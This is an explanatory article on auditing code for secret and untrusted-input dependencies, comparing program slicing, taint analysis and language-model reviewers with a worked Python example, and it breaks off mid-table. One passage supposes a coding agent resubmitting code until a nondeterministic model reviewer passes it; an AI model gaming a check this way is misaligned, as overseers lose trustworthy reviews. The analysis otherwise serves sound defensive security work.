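# Can a language model replace program slicing when auditing AI-generated code for dependencies on secrets and untrusted inputs?

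## What it means for code to depend on a secret or an untrusted input

In an information-flow audit, a reviewer examines a program's source code to check whether a secret, such as a password or an access key, can influence something an outsider sees. The reviewer also checks whether an outsider's input can influence an operation that an attacker could misuse, such as opening a file or running a database command. The influence may pass through many lines of code, and the line where the harm happens often looks safe.

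Computer scientists have worked on automatic methods for finding these dependencies since the 1970s. Program slicing collects all the statements that may affect a chosen variable at a chosen line. Taint analysis marks the values that come from a secret or from outside and follows the marks through the program. Both use fixed algorithms. An auditor could instead give the code to a language model and ask what depends on what. This is appealing when a language model also wrote the code, because such code arrives faster than people can read it. But in tests published since 2024, models made mistakes when they traced dependencies, especially those that run backward through the text or take several steps.

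Whether those mistakes rule the model out depends on what the auditor needs to know. The Python function below, which answers a web request, will serve as an example. Anyone can send the request, `req`, so its contents are untrusted. The other argument, `key`, is a secret that only the server should know.

```
1   def handle(req, key):
2       name = req["name"]
3       if not name: return None
4       tag = "guest"
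5       prev = ""
6       for part in name.split("/"):
7           path = "/srv/" + prev
8           prev = part
9       if key.startswith("A"):
10          tag = "staff"
11      log(tag)
12      return open(path)
```

The function takes a name from the request and stops if the name is empty. It then splits the name at each slash, builds a file path, writes a tag to a log and returns the opened file. Neither `key` nor the path is safe, though a quick reading can suggest otherwise. `key` seems safe because no line copies it anywhere. The path may seem safe because line 7 joins "/srv/" to `prev`, and the nearest assignment to `prev` above line 7 is the empty string at line 5.

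### Data dependence and control dependence

A statement has a data dependence on another statement if it uses a value that the other assigned. Line 12 opens `path`, which line 7 assigned, so line 12 has a data dependence on line 7. *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, 1987) gives a test for data dependence, which is whether swapping the two statements could leave a variable with the wrong value. If line 12 came before line 7, `path` would have no value when line 12 tried to open it.

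A statement can depend on several others for the value of one variable. Line 11 uses `tag`, whose value comes from line 4 in some runs and from line 10 in others. Anyone who analyses the code without running it has to list both lines.

A statement is control dependent on a condition that decides whether it runs. Line 10 runs only if the test at line 9 succeeds, so line 10 is control dependent on line 9. Ferrante and colleagues define this exactly using post-dominance. Statement W post-dominates statement V if every route from V to the end of the program passes through W. Statement Y is control dependent on condition X if Y does not post-dominate X, but some route leads from X to Y on which Y post-dominates every statement in between. Loosely, Y is certain to run if X goes one way and may not run if X goes the other.

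By this definition, line 11 is not control dependent on line 9, because the program writes to the log whether or not the key begins with "A". A reviewer who checks only whether the key decides if line 11 runs will find that it doesn't, and may stop there.

Line 3 can end the function early, so lines 4, 5, 6, 9, 11 and 12 are all directly control dependent on it, although none of them is inside its branch. The lines inside the loop and line 10 depend on it through one other line. Someone who watches the log can therefore tell whether a request carried a name by checking whether a new entry appears. The loop header at line 6 decides whether line 6 itself runs again, so it is control dependent on itself, which the definition allows.

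Real flaws can be reachable only through long chains of conditions. *CORE* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a set of dependency questions for testing language models, describes one in the routing program BABEL. An instruction there copies memory and may read past the end of a buffer, but an input reaches it only after passing five separate conditions. To tell whether an attacker can trigger the fault, an auditor has to know both where the copied values came from and which inputs reach the instruction.

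### How the key reaches the log

Information flow is the influence of one value on another through data dependence, control dependence or both. The standard division into explicit and implicit flows goes back to *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977). A flow is explicit if it goes through data dependence, as when a program assigns one variable to another. It is implicit if a condition on one value determines whether the program assigns something to another variable, even if it assigns only a constant.

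Denning and Denning illustrate the implicit case with two statements and a variable x that can only be 0 or 1. The program sets y to 1, then sets y to 0 if x is 0. Afterwards y always equals x, though no statement copies x into y.

Lines 4, 9 and 10 of `handle` follow the same pattern. Line 4 sets a default value, line 9 tests the secret, and line 10 overwrites the default depending on the result. The log receives "staff" if the key is "A7f2" and "guest" if it is "K7f2", so anyone who reads the log learns whether the key begins with "A". The full chain combines an implicit flow, from `key` through the test at line 9 to `tag` at line 10, with an explicit flow from `tag` to the log at line 11.

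The log reveals something about the key whether or not line 10 runs. When the log entry is "guest", the program has made no assignment under the influence of the key, but the reader has still learned something about it. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) use a similar case in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* to explain why monitoring a running program is a poor way to catch implicit flows. The monitor records the path the program took, but detecting the leak also requires information about which assignments the program could have made on the path it did not take.

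If keys are random strings of letters and digits, the first character has 62 possible values. The tag "staff" reveals that character, and "guest" rules out only one of the 62, so the tag leaks about 0.12 bits of information per key on average. This is little by itself, but repeating such a test can leak much more. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, a tutorial by Smith, gives a short Java program in which one bit of a secret decides whether an array access fails, and the program records in a public variable whether it failed. A loop repeats this to copy out 30 bits of the secret, again without any statement that assigns the secret to the public variable. Similarly, a version of `handle` that tested every character of the key against every possible value could reveal the whole key.

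### How the request reaches the file path

The request influences the file path through an ordinary explicit flow, but the order of the lines hides it. Line 8 puts untrusted text into `prev`, and line 7 uses that text on every pass through the loop after the first. Because line 7 comes before line 8, the code, read from top to bottom, appears to use `prev` before anything harmful has got into it.

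Suppose the request carries the name "a/b". Line 6 cuts it into "a" and "b", and the loop runs twice:

| Pass | `part` | `path` after line 7 | `prev` after line 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a" | "/srv/" | "a" |
| 2 | "b" | "/srv/a" | "b" |

On the first pass, `prev` is empty, so `path` is "/srv/". Line 8 then stores "a" in `prev`. On the second pass, line 7 uses that "a", so `path` becomes "/srv/a", which the function then opens. The loop ends after line 8 stores "b" in `prev`, so "b" never reaches `path`.

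The chain of direct dependencies, called a trace, runs from `name` (assigned at line 2) to `part` (line 6), `prev` (line 8), `path` (line 7), and then the call to `open` at line 12. It goes down to line 8, back up to line 7, and down again. A reviewer working backward from line 12 has to notice at line 7 that the loop also assigns `prev` further down, at line 8.

If the name contains no slash, the loop runs once and no text from the request enters the path. Someone who tested the function only with names like "report" would never see the dependency.

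### Sources, sinks and sanitisers

A source is where a secret or an untrusted value enters the program, and a sink is where its arrival would do harm. Both sources in `handle` are arguments at line 1, `key` for the secret and `req` for untrusted text. The call to `log` at line 11 is a sink for secrets if people who should not know the key can read the log. The call to `open` at line 12 is a sink for untrusted text.

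Before any tracing begins, someone has to choose the sources and sinks by judging who may know or influence what. The code alone doesn't determine which calls are sinks. For example, line 11 would do no harm if only the holder of the key could read the log.

CVE-2017-5638, a well-known flaw in the web framework Apache Struts 2, fits the same scheme. Xie and colleagues use a shortened version of it to illustrate data dependence. The program read a header from an incoming web request into a string, then passed the string to a function that evaluates expressions. The header is the source, the evaluation is the sink, and a single assignment links them. `handle` does something similar in more steps.

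A sanitiser is code that makes an untrusted value safe for a given sink. `handle` has no proper sanitiser. Line 3 rejects only empty names. The split at line 6 gives some protection by accident. On a Linux server, slashes separate directories, and the split leaves no slash in any piece of the name, so an attacker who sends "../../etc/passwd" gets the path "/srv/etc" instead of the password file. But the attacker can still send "backup.sql/x" to get "/srv/backup.sql", and can get any other file directly in `/srv` the same way. A proper sanitiser would check, just before line 12, that `path` is on a fixed list of public files.

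The definition includes the words "for a given sink" because a cleaning step that works for one sink may not work for another. Replacing angle brackets, for example, makes text safe to show on a web page but does nothing to make a file path safe. An auditor who finds a cleaning step between source and sink still has to check that it is right for that sink.

### Noninterference: comparing two runs

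So far "influence" has meant a chain of dependencies in the program's text. We can also define the absence of influence by the program's behavior alone. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) does this for computer systems with several users. Group A does not interfere with group B if nothing A's members do with a given set of commands changes what B's members see. Formally, B's output must stay the same when all of A's uses of those commands are removed from the system's history.

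A program satisfies noninterference if changing a protected input never changes a given observable output. Smith states this as a comparison of any two runs of the program that start with the same public values but may start with different secrets. If both runs finish, their public results must be the same.

Applied to `handle`, let L(r, k) stand for what the function writes to the log when the request is r and the key is k. The key does not interfere with the log if

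L(r, k₁) = L(r, k₂) for every request r and every pair of keys k₁ and k₂.

Four runs show how the comparison works:

| Run | Name in the request | Key | Log entry | File opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a/b" | "A7f2" | "staff" | /srv/a |
| 2 | "a/b" | "K7f2" | "guest" | /srv/a |
| 3 | "c/b" | "K7f2" | "guest" | /srv/c |
| 4 | "c/d" | "K7f2" | "guest" | /srv/c |

The inputs to runs 1 and 2 differ only in the key, but the log entries also differ, which proves that the key interferes with the log. No single run could prove this, because a log entry of "guest" is not unusual on its own. Sabelfeld and Myers make the general point that confidentiality is a property of the whole set of possible runs.

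Agreement between two runs proves much less. Runs 3 and 4 open the same file even though their requests differ, but runs 2 and 3 show that the request does influence which file the code opens.

The definition depends on a *given* observable output, which someone has to choose. Besides seeing a program's written results, outsiders can sometimes time it, measure its power consumption, or notice that it never finishes. Smith describes a program whose two branches appear to do the same amount of work. On one server, it took twice as long when the secret was 0 because of how the processor stored recently used data. Denning and Denning's method does not cover such channels, and this audit excludes them too. For `handle`, the outputs that count are the log entry and the opened file.

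A dependency in a program's text does not always produce interference in its behaviour. If line 10 also set `tag` to "guest", the whole chain from `key` to the log would remain, but the log entry would be the same for every key, so noninterference would hold. A tool that reports every chain would then raise a false alarm, which is a reported dependency that cannot occur. The opposite error is a missed flow, a real dependency that the tool does not report.

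No algorithm can avoid both missed flows and false alarms on all programs. Denning and Denning show this with a single line that sets y to 0 if some arbitrary computation on x finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether this line leaks x could also tell whether any computation finishes, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general procedure can do that. Their method therefore rejects any program whose text contains a forbidden flow, even if no run could carry it out. It allows some false alarms so that it misses no flows of the kinds it covers.

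### Two forms of one question

A leaked secret and a hijacked file path are formally almost the same problem, though they look different and different teams often deal with them. To test whether the key affects the log, the auditor holds the request fixed, varies the key and watches the log. To test whether the request affects which file opens, the auditor varies the request instead, holds the key fixed and watches the file path. Let F(r, k) be the path that the function opens for request r and key k. The request does not interfere with the path when F(r₁, k) = F(r₂, k) for every key and every pair of requests, which is the earlier equation with the roles of key and request exchanged.

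Sabelfeld and Myers credit Biba, an early writer on computer security, with observing that confidentiality means keeping information from flowing *to* the wrong destinations, and integrity means keeping it from flowing *from* the wrong origins. In Smith's notation, the same rules cover both. Variables are labeled "low" or "high" for secrecy, and "untainted" or "tainted" for integrity, and the rules forbid flows from high to low or from tainted to untainted. A method that traces dependencies well for secrets should therefore do so for untrusted inputs, and a method that loses track in loops or branches will do so for both.

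In practice, neither audit can require full noninterference. A server that opened the same file for every request would be useless, and a login page has to reveal whether the password was right. For untrusted inputs, a sanitiser allows an exception by letting the request choose a file, but only from a harmless list. For secrets, the exception is declassification, a deliberate decision to release some fact. Perhaps the programmer who wrote `handle` used the first letter of the key to record whether the caller was staff, and meant to log that fact. Tracing can establish that the fact is released, but the key's owner has to decide whether it should be.

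Sabelfeld and Myers also point out a limit to the symmetry. A program can ruin the integrity of its results without an outsider's involvement, by computing them incorrectly. `handle` probably computes its path incorrectly, since it drops the last piece of every name. When a user asks for "a/b", it opens "/srv/a", though the user presumably wanted "/srv/a/b". No information-flow analysis will flag that as a bug.

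### The argument against the language model

A model reviewer is a language model that reads code and reports dependencies or flaws. The case against using one has four steps, which rely on the terms above.

1. An audit for hidden dependencies needs complete backward tracing. For each sink, the auditor has to find every source that can influence it.
2. Language models make errors in backward tracing.
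3. Program slicers do not.
4. So a language model cannot be the reasoning step of the audit.

The "reasoning step" is the part of the audit that determines whether a given source can influence a given sink. It comes after choosing the sources and sinks and before repairing the code.

Good reasons support Step 1. An attacker needs only one flow, so a review that finds nine out of ten has not made the program safe. Sabelfeld and Myers hold that confidence in a system should come from a rigorous analysis of the whole system, and they consider manual analysis infeasible for modern systems. But "complete" can mean that the auditor finds every source that reaches a sink, or that the auditor also lists every variable and line on the way, which is far more demanding. For `handle`, the less demanding version requires answering four yes-or-no questions, one for each pairing of a source (`key` or `req`)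 with a sink (`log` or `open`).

The evidence for step 2 is recent and fairly direct. When Xie and colleagues asked ten models whether one variable depends on another, scores fell by up to 49.5% when the source came after the target in the text, as in lines 7 and 8 of `handle`. All ten models date from mid-2025 or earlier and are now several generations old. A later benchmark with nearly the same name, *CoRE* (2026), still found eight leading models relying on shortcuts instead of following the program's steps, which it calls "superficial execution".

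Step 3 is true only with qualifications. Ferrante and colleagues note that nobody can compute the exact conditions under which a statement runs, although an algorithm can safely list all the conditions that might matter. A slicer that "does not err" therefore lists too much rather than too little. A suitable tool may also not exist. Xie and colleagues wanted correct answers for 180 short functions in C/C++, Java and Python, and first tried to get them from existing analysers. They gave up because the leading tools mostly work on a translated form of the program, so the results do not map neatly onto the variables in the source text, and because they knew of no practical tool that could find the dependencies they wanted in Python. They wrote their own tool to produce first drafts and had people correct these by hand, which took each annotator an average of 37 minutes per function. The annotators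 had at least five years' experience of program analysis but agreed with each other only 87.5% of the time, so unaided human review is evidently not a fully reliable standard either.

Step 4 follows from the other three only if we add the premise that a method with errors of this sort is unfit for the reasoning step, whatever else is used with it. Every available method makes errors. Whether the model is fit for that step depends on which errors it makes, how often it makes them, and whether anyone can catch them in time.

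### What "reliably replace" would require

A language model could reliably replace a slicer if it missed few flows, raised a tolerable number of false alarms, gave the same answer each time and supplied evidence that others could check. A model can meet some of these requirements and fail others.

Missed flows matter most because nobody investigates a flow that wasn't reported. If a reviewer overlooks the link between `key` and the log, it reports "no dependency" and the code ships with the leak. The model's missed flows should be compared with those of the slicer as people use it, on real code in the same language, including what the slicer misses when the code breaks its assumptions, because the slicer would also fail a standard of zero missed flows under all conditions.

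False alarms take work to check, and their number grows with the size of the code. If a program has 10,000 pairs of a source and a sink, and real flows connect 20 of them, a reviewer that wrongly reports 5% of the unconnected pairs produces 499 false alarms, about 25 for every real flow. People checking such a list soon begin to skim it and miss real flows that the reviewer found. In `handle`, a report that the key influences which file opens would be a false alarm.

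A slicer produces the same slice from the same code and settings, but a language model may answer differently from one run to the next. Suppose a model reviewing code misses a flow in one run out of ten, independently each time. A developer or coding agent that resubmits the same code until it passes will then get it through within ten attempts about 65% of the time. Using a reviewer whose answers vary therefore requires a rule about who may request another review and which answer counts.

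Checkable evidence lets someone other than the reviewer confirm the answer. For a reported dependency, this evidence is the trace. If a reviewer claims that the key reaches the log through lines 9, 10 and 11, a colleague or a simple program can check each link separately: line 9 tests `key`, line 10 runs only if the test succeeds and sets `tag`, and line 11 writes `tag` to the log. This check works regardless of how the reviewer reached the claim or whether it would reach the same claim again. A verdict of "no dependency" comes with no trace, so it can't be checked this way.

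## How a program slicer finds dependencies and what its answer guarantees

A program slicer builds a graph of a program's direct dependencies, then searches it backward from a chosen point. Programmers do something similar in their heads when they debug. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) cites an earlier study that observed this in experienced programmers, and gives the definition that later work builds on. The slicing criterion is a statement together with a set of variables. A slice is any program that you can get by deleting statements from the original, as long as those variables still take the same values at that statement on every input for which the original halts.

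By this definition every program is a slice of itself, so the difficulty lies in finding a smaller one.

### Building the dependence graph

The slicer starts with a control-flow graph, which has a node for each statement and arrows from it to every statement that could run next. In `handle`, most arrows lead from one line to the line below. Line 3 also has an arrow to the exit, for the early return. Line 6 leads either into the loop at line 7 or past it to line 9, and line 8 leads back to line 6. Line 9 leads to line 10 or line 11. These arrows assume that every call returns normally, and exceptions would add more.

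To find the data dependences, the slicer works out which assignments reach each line. An assignment reaches a line if some route through the graph connects them without passing another assignment to the same variable. Compilers have long computed this with two rules, applied to every line n:

in(n) = the union of out(p), for every line p with an arrow to n

out(n) = in(n), minus any earlier assignments to the variable that n sets, plus n's own assignment

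All the sets start empty, and the slicer applies the rules repeatedly until nothing changes. For `prev`, this takes three rounds. In the first, only the assignment at line 5 reaches line 7. Line 8 then replaces it with its own assignment, which follows the arrow back to line 6, the top of the loop. In the second round, both assignments reach line 7. The third round changes nothing, so the slicer records that line 7 depends on lines 5 and 8.

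The slicer therefore needs one more round of the same arithmetic to find that line 7 depends on a line below it. Horwitz, Reps and Binkley call such a dependence "loop carried" in *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs*, but their slicing algorithm follows it like any other.

The rules allow for every route in the graph, including some that no run can take. One route in `handle` skips the loop and never assigns `path`. No run takes that route, because splitting a non-empty string in Python always gives at least one piece, but the slicer does not use that fact. Ferrante and colleagues handle routes that don't assign a variable by assuming that every variable starts with the value "undefined".

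Control dependences come from post-dominance. Ferrante and colleagues first arrange the lines in a tree, where each line's parent is the nearest line certain to run after it. Line 4's parent is line 5, followed upward by lines 6, 9, 11, 12 and the exit. Line 7's parent is line 8, whose parent is line 6. Line 10's parent is line 11. Line 3's parent is the exit, because the early return means no other line is certain to run after it.

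The algorithm then looks for arrows in the control-flow graph that lead from a line A to a line B that does not post-dominate A. For each one, it climbs the tree from B until it gets to A's parent, and marks every line it passes as control dependent on A. `handle` has three such arrows:

- For the arrow from 3 to 4, the climb passes lines 4, 5, 6, 9, 11 and 12 before it reaches the exit.
- For the arrow from 6 to 7, it passes lines 7, 8 and 6 and stops at line 9.
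- For the arrow from 9 to 10, it passes only line 10.

Putting both kinds of dependence together gives what Ferrante and colleagues call the program dependence graph:

| Line | Data dependence on | Control dependence on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (`req`) | – |
| 3 | 2 (`name`) | – |
| 4 | – | 3 |
| 5 | – | 3 |
| 6 | 2 (`name`) | 3, 6 |
| 7 | 5, 8 (`prev`) | 6 |
| 8 | 6 (`part`) | 6 |
| 9 | 1 (`key`) | 3 |
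| 10 | – | 9 |
| 11 | 4, 10 (`tag`) | 3 |
| 12 | 7 (`path`) | 3 |

### Searching the graph backward

Once the graph exists, the slicer keeps a list of lines to process, starting with the line in the criterion. It takes a line off the list, marks it, and adds every unmarked line on which that line directly depends. It repeats these steps until the list is empty.

For `path` at line 12, the search first adds lines 7 and 3. Line 7 adds lines 5, 6 and 8, line 3 adds line 2, and line 2 adds line 1. The backward slice is therefore lines 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12. For `tag` at line 11, the search first adds lines 3, 4 and 10. Line 10 adds line 9, and line 3 again leads to lines 2 and 1. The slice for `tag` is therefore lines 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 10 and 11.

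Line 1 is in both slices, but it supplies both `req` and `key`, and the auditor needs to know which one affects each sink. Horwitz and colleagues give each parameter its own node, so the slicer can distinguish them. The search from `path` reaches `req` but not `key`. The search from `tag` reaches `key` through line 9 and `req` through line 3, because line 3 determines whether the function writes a log entry. The auditor now has answers to all four questions about `handle`. The request influences both sinks, and the key influences only the log.

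When the slicer reports that one line depends on another, it can show the path between them by recording which dependence led it to each line. It reports no dependence only after following every dependence it found without connecting the two lines.

*The Program Dependence Graph in a Software Development Environment* (Ottenstein and Ottenstein, 1984) introduced slicing on a program dependence graph, where each slice takes time proportional to the graph's size. Weiser's original method repeated the data-flow calculation for every slice. His system took about 36 hours of processor time to compute the output-related slices of 19 student compilers, each with fewer than a thousand statements.

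### Following calls into other functions

Real programs consist of many functions, and a dependency may pass through several. Imagine that the programmer adds a helper to remove stray spaces, and uses it on both the name and the key:

```
    def trim(s):
        return s.strip()

2       name = trim(req["name"])
9       if trim(key).startswith("A"):
```

A slicer can draw a graph for each function and connect them with edges from each argument to the parameter `s` and from the result of `trim` back to each place that called it, but a plain backward search on this graph finds a false dependency. Starting from `path`, it reaches `name`, then the result of `trim`, then `s`, and then both arguments passed to `s`, one of which is `key`. This route enters `trim` from line 9 and returns to line 2. No run can do that, since a call always returns to the place that made it, so the reported flow from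 the key to the file path is a false alarm.

Horwitz and colleagues demonstrate this flaw in Weiser's method on a small program that adds the numbers from 1 to 10 using helper functions. When they slice for the counter, the method returns the whole program, including the running total, which has no effect on the counter.

Their remedy is the system dependence graph, which contains a dependence graph for every function, the edges connecting those graphs, and what later authors call summary edges. If a function's result depends on one of its parameters, a summary edge at each call connects the matching argument directly to the result. The slicer computes these edges from the function's own code before it takes any slices.

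The search then has two phases. In the first, the slicer may go up from a function to its callers, but it follows the summary edge across each call instead of entering the called function. In the second, it starts from everything marked so far and may go down into called functions, but not back up to their callers. With `trim`, the first phase goes from `path` to `name` and across the call at line 2 to `req["name"]`. The second phase enters `trim` and marks its body. Because this phase cannot go back up to callers, it does not reach the call at line 9, and `key` stays outside the slice.

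*An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) found that slices are 50% larger when the slicer ignores the calling context, meaning that it doesn't match calls with returns. The study covers all the slices of 43 programs of up to 136,000 lines.

### From an unreached secret to noninterference

Deleting the four lines outside the slice for `path` leaves a shorter function:

```
1   def handle(req, key):
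2       name = req["name"]
3       if not name: return None
5       prev = ""
6       for part in name.split("/"):
7           path = "/srv/" + prev
8           prev = part
12      return open(path)
```

The body no longer mentions `key`, which is almost a proof that the key cannot influence the path. Let F(r, k) again be the path that the original function opens, and let F′(r, k) be the path that the shorter one opens. For any request r and any two keys,

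F(r, k₁) = F′(r, k₁) = F′(r, k₂) = F(r, k₂).

The outer equalities hold because a slice preserves the values in its criterion, and the middle one holds because the shorter function does not use the key. Together, they show that the key does not affect the path, a property called noninterference.

In *Proving Information Flow Noninterference by Reusing a Machine-Checked Correctness Proof for Slicing*, Wasserrab and Lohner carry out this argument in full for programs with procedure calls. They add one node at the start of the program that assigns all the secret variables, and one at the end that reads all the public ones. They prove that if the backward slice from the end node does not contain the start node, any two finished runs with the same public inputs have the same public results. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked every step of the proof.

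The theorem covers the two-phase algorithm of Horwitz and colleagues, which people can run in practice. *On PDG-based noninterference and its modular proof* (2009), an earlier paper from the same research programme, contains the first machine-checked proof of this kind, for slices within a single function. Until then, the method's basic correctness had been proved only by hand.

The same result applies to untrusted inputs, since the rules for secrecy and integrity match. Hammer and Snelting's *Flow-Sensitive, Context-Sensitive, and Object-sensitive Information Flow Control* presents dependence graphs as a way to check both whether secrets can leak and whether outsiders can influence critical computations.

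The guarantee has conditions, and an auditor who relies on it has to know them:

- The program is deterministic, so from any given state it can take only one next step. Threads that race each other break this condition.
- Both runs finish.
- The starting state already contains everything the program will read later.
- The observer sees only the final values of the public variables. A log fits if we treat everything written to it as one public variable.
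- Each variable is secret or public throughout the run.
- The graph correctly records what every statement reads and writes, and which statements can follow it.

The theorem compares only runs that finish, so it can hold even when a slice misses a leak caused by the program hanging. If the line `while key.startswith("A"): pass` is added just before line 12, the function hangs when the key begins with "A" and otherwise opens the file as before. Someone waiting for a response can therefore learn whether the key begins with "A". But the slice for `path` doesn't change, because line 12 lies on every route from the new loop to the exit and so is not control dependent on the loop.

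For a similar reason, Weiser excludes programs that do not halt. He notes that nobody can guarantee that a slice will run forever whenever the original does.

If the new loop ran for one second instead of forever, the key would leak through the response time, and the slicer would again report no dependency. The audit defined earlier excludes timing and failure to finish, so neither example counts as a missed flow here. But an outsider may still be able to learn something about the key even when the slicer finds no dependency.

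### Why slices contain too much

A slice contains every secret that can influence the output, but it may also contain secrets that do not. The standard example is a line such as `y = s - s`. Because the line uses `s`, every slice that contains it also contains the source of `s`, even though `y` is always 0 for whole numbers. Wasserrab and Lohner mention the equivalent pair of statements `l = h; l = l - h`, which slicing rejects as insecure. They credit other researchers with a theorem-prover method that can prove the pair secure, but the published examples of that method are very small.

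A cleverer slicer could recognise subtraction of a value from itself, but it could not recognise every such case, because no algorithm can always find the smallest slice. In Weiser's proof, a program reads x and chooses between two branches. One branch performs an arbitrary computation that does not involve x, then sets x to 1. The other sets x to 2, and the program then prints x. The smallest slice for the printed value contains the assignment of 1 exactly when the arbitrary computation finishes. An algorithm that always found the smallest slice could therefore decide whether any given computation finishes, which no algorithm can do. Denning and Denning had already given the same reason why flow analysis cannot be exact.

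Slicers over-approximate by including every statement they cannot rule out as a dependency. With the most precise slicer in the 2007 study, the average slice still contained just under a third of the program, which would be about 45,000 lines in a 136,000-line program.

Control dependence accounts for some of this. Because line 3 of `handle` can end the function early, everything important after it depends on the request. If line 12 opened the fixed file "/srv/index" instead of `path`, the slicer would still report that the request influences the call to `open`. The report would be true, since an empty name prevents the file from opening, but useless to an auditor who wants to know whether an attacker can choose the file. Most web handlers begin with a check like line 3, so many of the dependencies a slicer reports will be real but harmless.

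An auditor who wants a yes-or-no answer for each source does not need to read 45,000 lines. But a bigger slice probably contains more sources, and someone has to examine the trace for each one.

### Code that hides its dependencies

A missed flow requires a missing edge, and slicers lose edges in code whose behavior is hard to determine from its text. In this fragment, two names refer to the same dictionary:

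```
meta = {"tag": "guest"}
info = meta
info["tag"] = key
log(meta["tag"])
```

The last line writes the key to the log, though the key was stored under the name `info` and read under the name `meta`. A slicer that matches variables by name would miss this. Horwitz and colleagues give two sound ways to handle shared memory. The slicer can make a separate copy of each function for every possible pattern of sharing, which is precise, but the work may grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Or it can keep one copy and add an edge wherever two names might refer to the same memory. This takes less computation but adds false dependencies. In their example, the resulting slice contains the whole program, including two parts that have no effect on the result.

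C is harder still to analyze because a program can calculate a memory address and write to it. Ferrante and colleagues warn that C pointers can make it impossible to build the graph. In the worst case, the slicer has to assume that any two objects might be the same, so it treats almost everything as depending on everything else. They suggest asking the programmer for help.

Calls raise a similar problem when the source code doesn't determine which code will run. Line 9 of `handle` calls `key.startswith`. This is harmless if `key` is an ordinary string, but Python doesn't require the programmer to declare its type, and an object of another type could have its own `startswith` that does anything. To handle this dynamic dispatch soundly, a slicer must include every method that might run, which it can do if it has the complete program. Smaragdakis, a program analysis researcher, points out in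 a set of slides that even a method with only one visible version is uncertain, because the program may load another version while it runs.

Reflection lets a program choose a class or method by a name it computes while running. In Smaragdakis's example, a Java program looks up a class from a string. To be sound, the analyser would have to assume that the string could name any class, which he considers too imprecise to be useful. `eval`, which runs text as code, is even harder to analyse. If a configuration file contains the text `log(key)` and the program passes it to `eval`, the whole key goes into the log, though no line of the source code connects the key to the log.

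Library code is a more ordinary gap. Even for `handle`, the slicer needs information about how the outputs of `split` and `startswith` depend on their inputs, but the code for these functions is not part of the program. Weiser assumes that unseen code reads and changes every external variable. Horwitz and colleagues similarly assume that every output of a missing function depends on every input, unless someone supplies a more precise library summary. Both defaults are sound, but a supplied summary is sound only if it omits no dependencies.

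### What practical tools leave out

A slicer could treat all these features soundly by assuming the worst about each one, but builders of practical tools mostly choose not to. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they knew of deliberately made unsound choices. The ten included researchers at universities, Microsoft, Google and Samsung, and several had built such tools themselves.

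They explain the choice as an engineering compromise. If an analyser assumes that `eval` could do anything, it reports many dependencies that never occur, and its results grow so large that the analysis can't finish in reasonable time on a big program. So a practical tool may assume that `eval` does nothing unless the tool can work out in advance what text `eval` will run. They propose the word "soundy" for a tool that over-approximates most of a language but deliberately ignores a few difficult features that experts know about.

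Livshits and colleagues call these features nearly ubiquitous and observe that very few JavaScript programs above a certain size avoid `eval`. They say tools also commonly ignore pointer arithmetic in C and C++, reflection and calls to non-Java code in Java, and data that JavaScript passes through the contents of a web page. Ignoring reflection can hide much of a Java program from the analyser. Livshits and colleagues also asked experts for a reliable survey of how often C and C++ programs use such features, and nobody could name one. Without such figures, an auditor cannot easily estimate how many flows a soundy tool misses.

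Livshits and colleagues include security analysis among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness. This is reasonable for a tool that looks for flaws, since every flaw it finds is a gain, but much less so for an audit meant to show that a secret does *not* reach a log. A later article in Communications of the ACM argues that avoiding missed errors should take priority because they generally do more damage than false alarms, but it accepts that toolmakers build analysers in stages and may at first leave out exceptions and reflection.

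Leaving out exceptions can change the slice even in a program as small as `handle`. If `log` can fail, line 12 runs only when line 11 succeeds, so line 12 is control dependent on line 11. The slice for `path` then includes `tag`, and therefore the key. This is a false alarm if `log` never fails, but if `log` fails on "staff" and not on "guest", it is a real flow that the slice given earlier misses.

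### Do slicers err?

The third step of the argument against language models was that slicers make no errors in backward tracing. For the argument to work, this has to mean that slicers miss no flows, because they raise false alarms by design.

If the graph is complete and the program meets the conditions, the algorithm's two-phase search cannot miss a dependency, no matter how many steps the dependency spans or what order the lines appear in. Wasserrab and Lohner's proof of this is about as strong as evidence gets, although they apply it only to a small teaching language and Jinja, a model of a large subset of Java. They left out a necessary condition at first, and noticed only when they tried to fit the proof to a particular language.

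Not every slicing tool guarantees a complete slice. *Program Slicing in the Era of Large Language Models* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Mohajer and colleagues, 2024) graded language models against slices of 100 short Java programs. To produce those slices, the researchers ran two established slicers, then verified the output by hand and adapted it where necessary. This is only mild evidence against the tools, since a slice can need correction because it contains too much. But the researchers did not treat the slicers' output as correct without checking it, even for solutions to programming puzzles.

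The flows a slicer misses have identifiable causes, which an auditor can look for. If a tool ignores `eval` and reflection, for example, the auditor can search the code for them. `handle` contains neither, so if `key` is an ordinary string, the summaries for the library calls are right, and `log` cannot fail, the slicer's verdict that the key does not influence the path is as reliable as the theorem. A large web application probably uses such features in many places, some of them deep inside libraries. For the affected parts of the program, "no dependency" means only that the tool found none.

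A slicer is therefore guaranteed to miss no flows only if the code stays within the slicer's assumptions, and the auditor has to establish that it does. For Python, the auditor also has to find a suitable slicer, which Xie and colleagues could not do.

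## How taint analysis differs from slicing and what it misses

Many code security tools use taint analysis instead of slicing. Taint analysis usually follows marked values through data dependence alone, so it raises fewer false alarms than slicing but misses some real flows that a slicer would report.

### Following the marks

A taint analyser needs four lists before it starts: the sources, the sinks, the sanitisers, and the summaries of how library calls pass values on. It then works out, for every line n, which variables may hold a marked value just after that line. As in slicing, in(n) collects what arrives at line n from the lines that can run just before it. Only the rule for out(n) is different:

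out(n) = in(n), plus x if line n computes x from a marked value, or minus x if line n computes x from clean values only

Here x is the variable that line n assigns. A line that assigns nothing passes the set on unchanged. The analyser starts with only the source marked and, like a slicer, repeats the rules until a whole round changes nothing, a state called a fixed point. It always reaches one because the sets never shrink between rounds and `handle` has only seven variables and twelve lines.

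To find out whether the request can influence the file path, the analyser marks `req` and treats `open` as the sink. Line 2 passes the mark to `name`. Both variables stay marked from then on, so the table leaves them out:

| Round | Marked after line 6 | Marked after line 8 | Marked on reaching line 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
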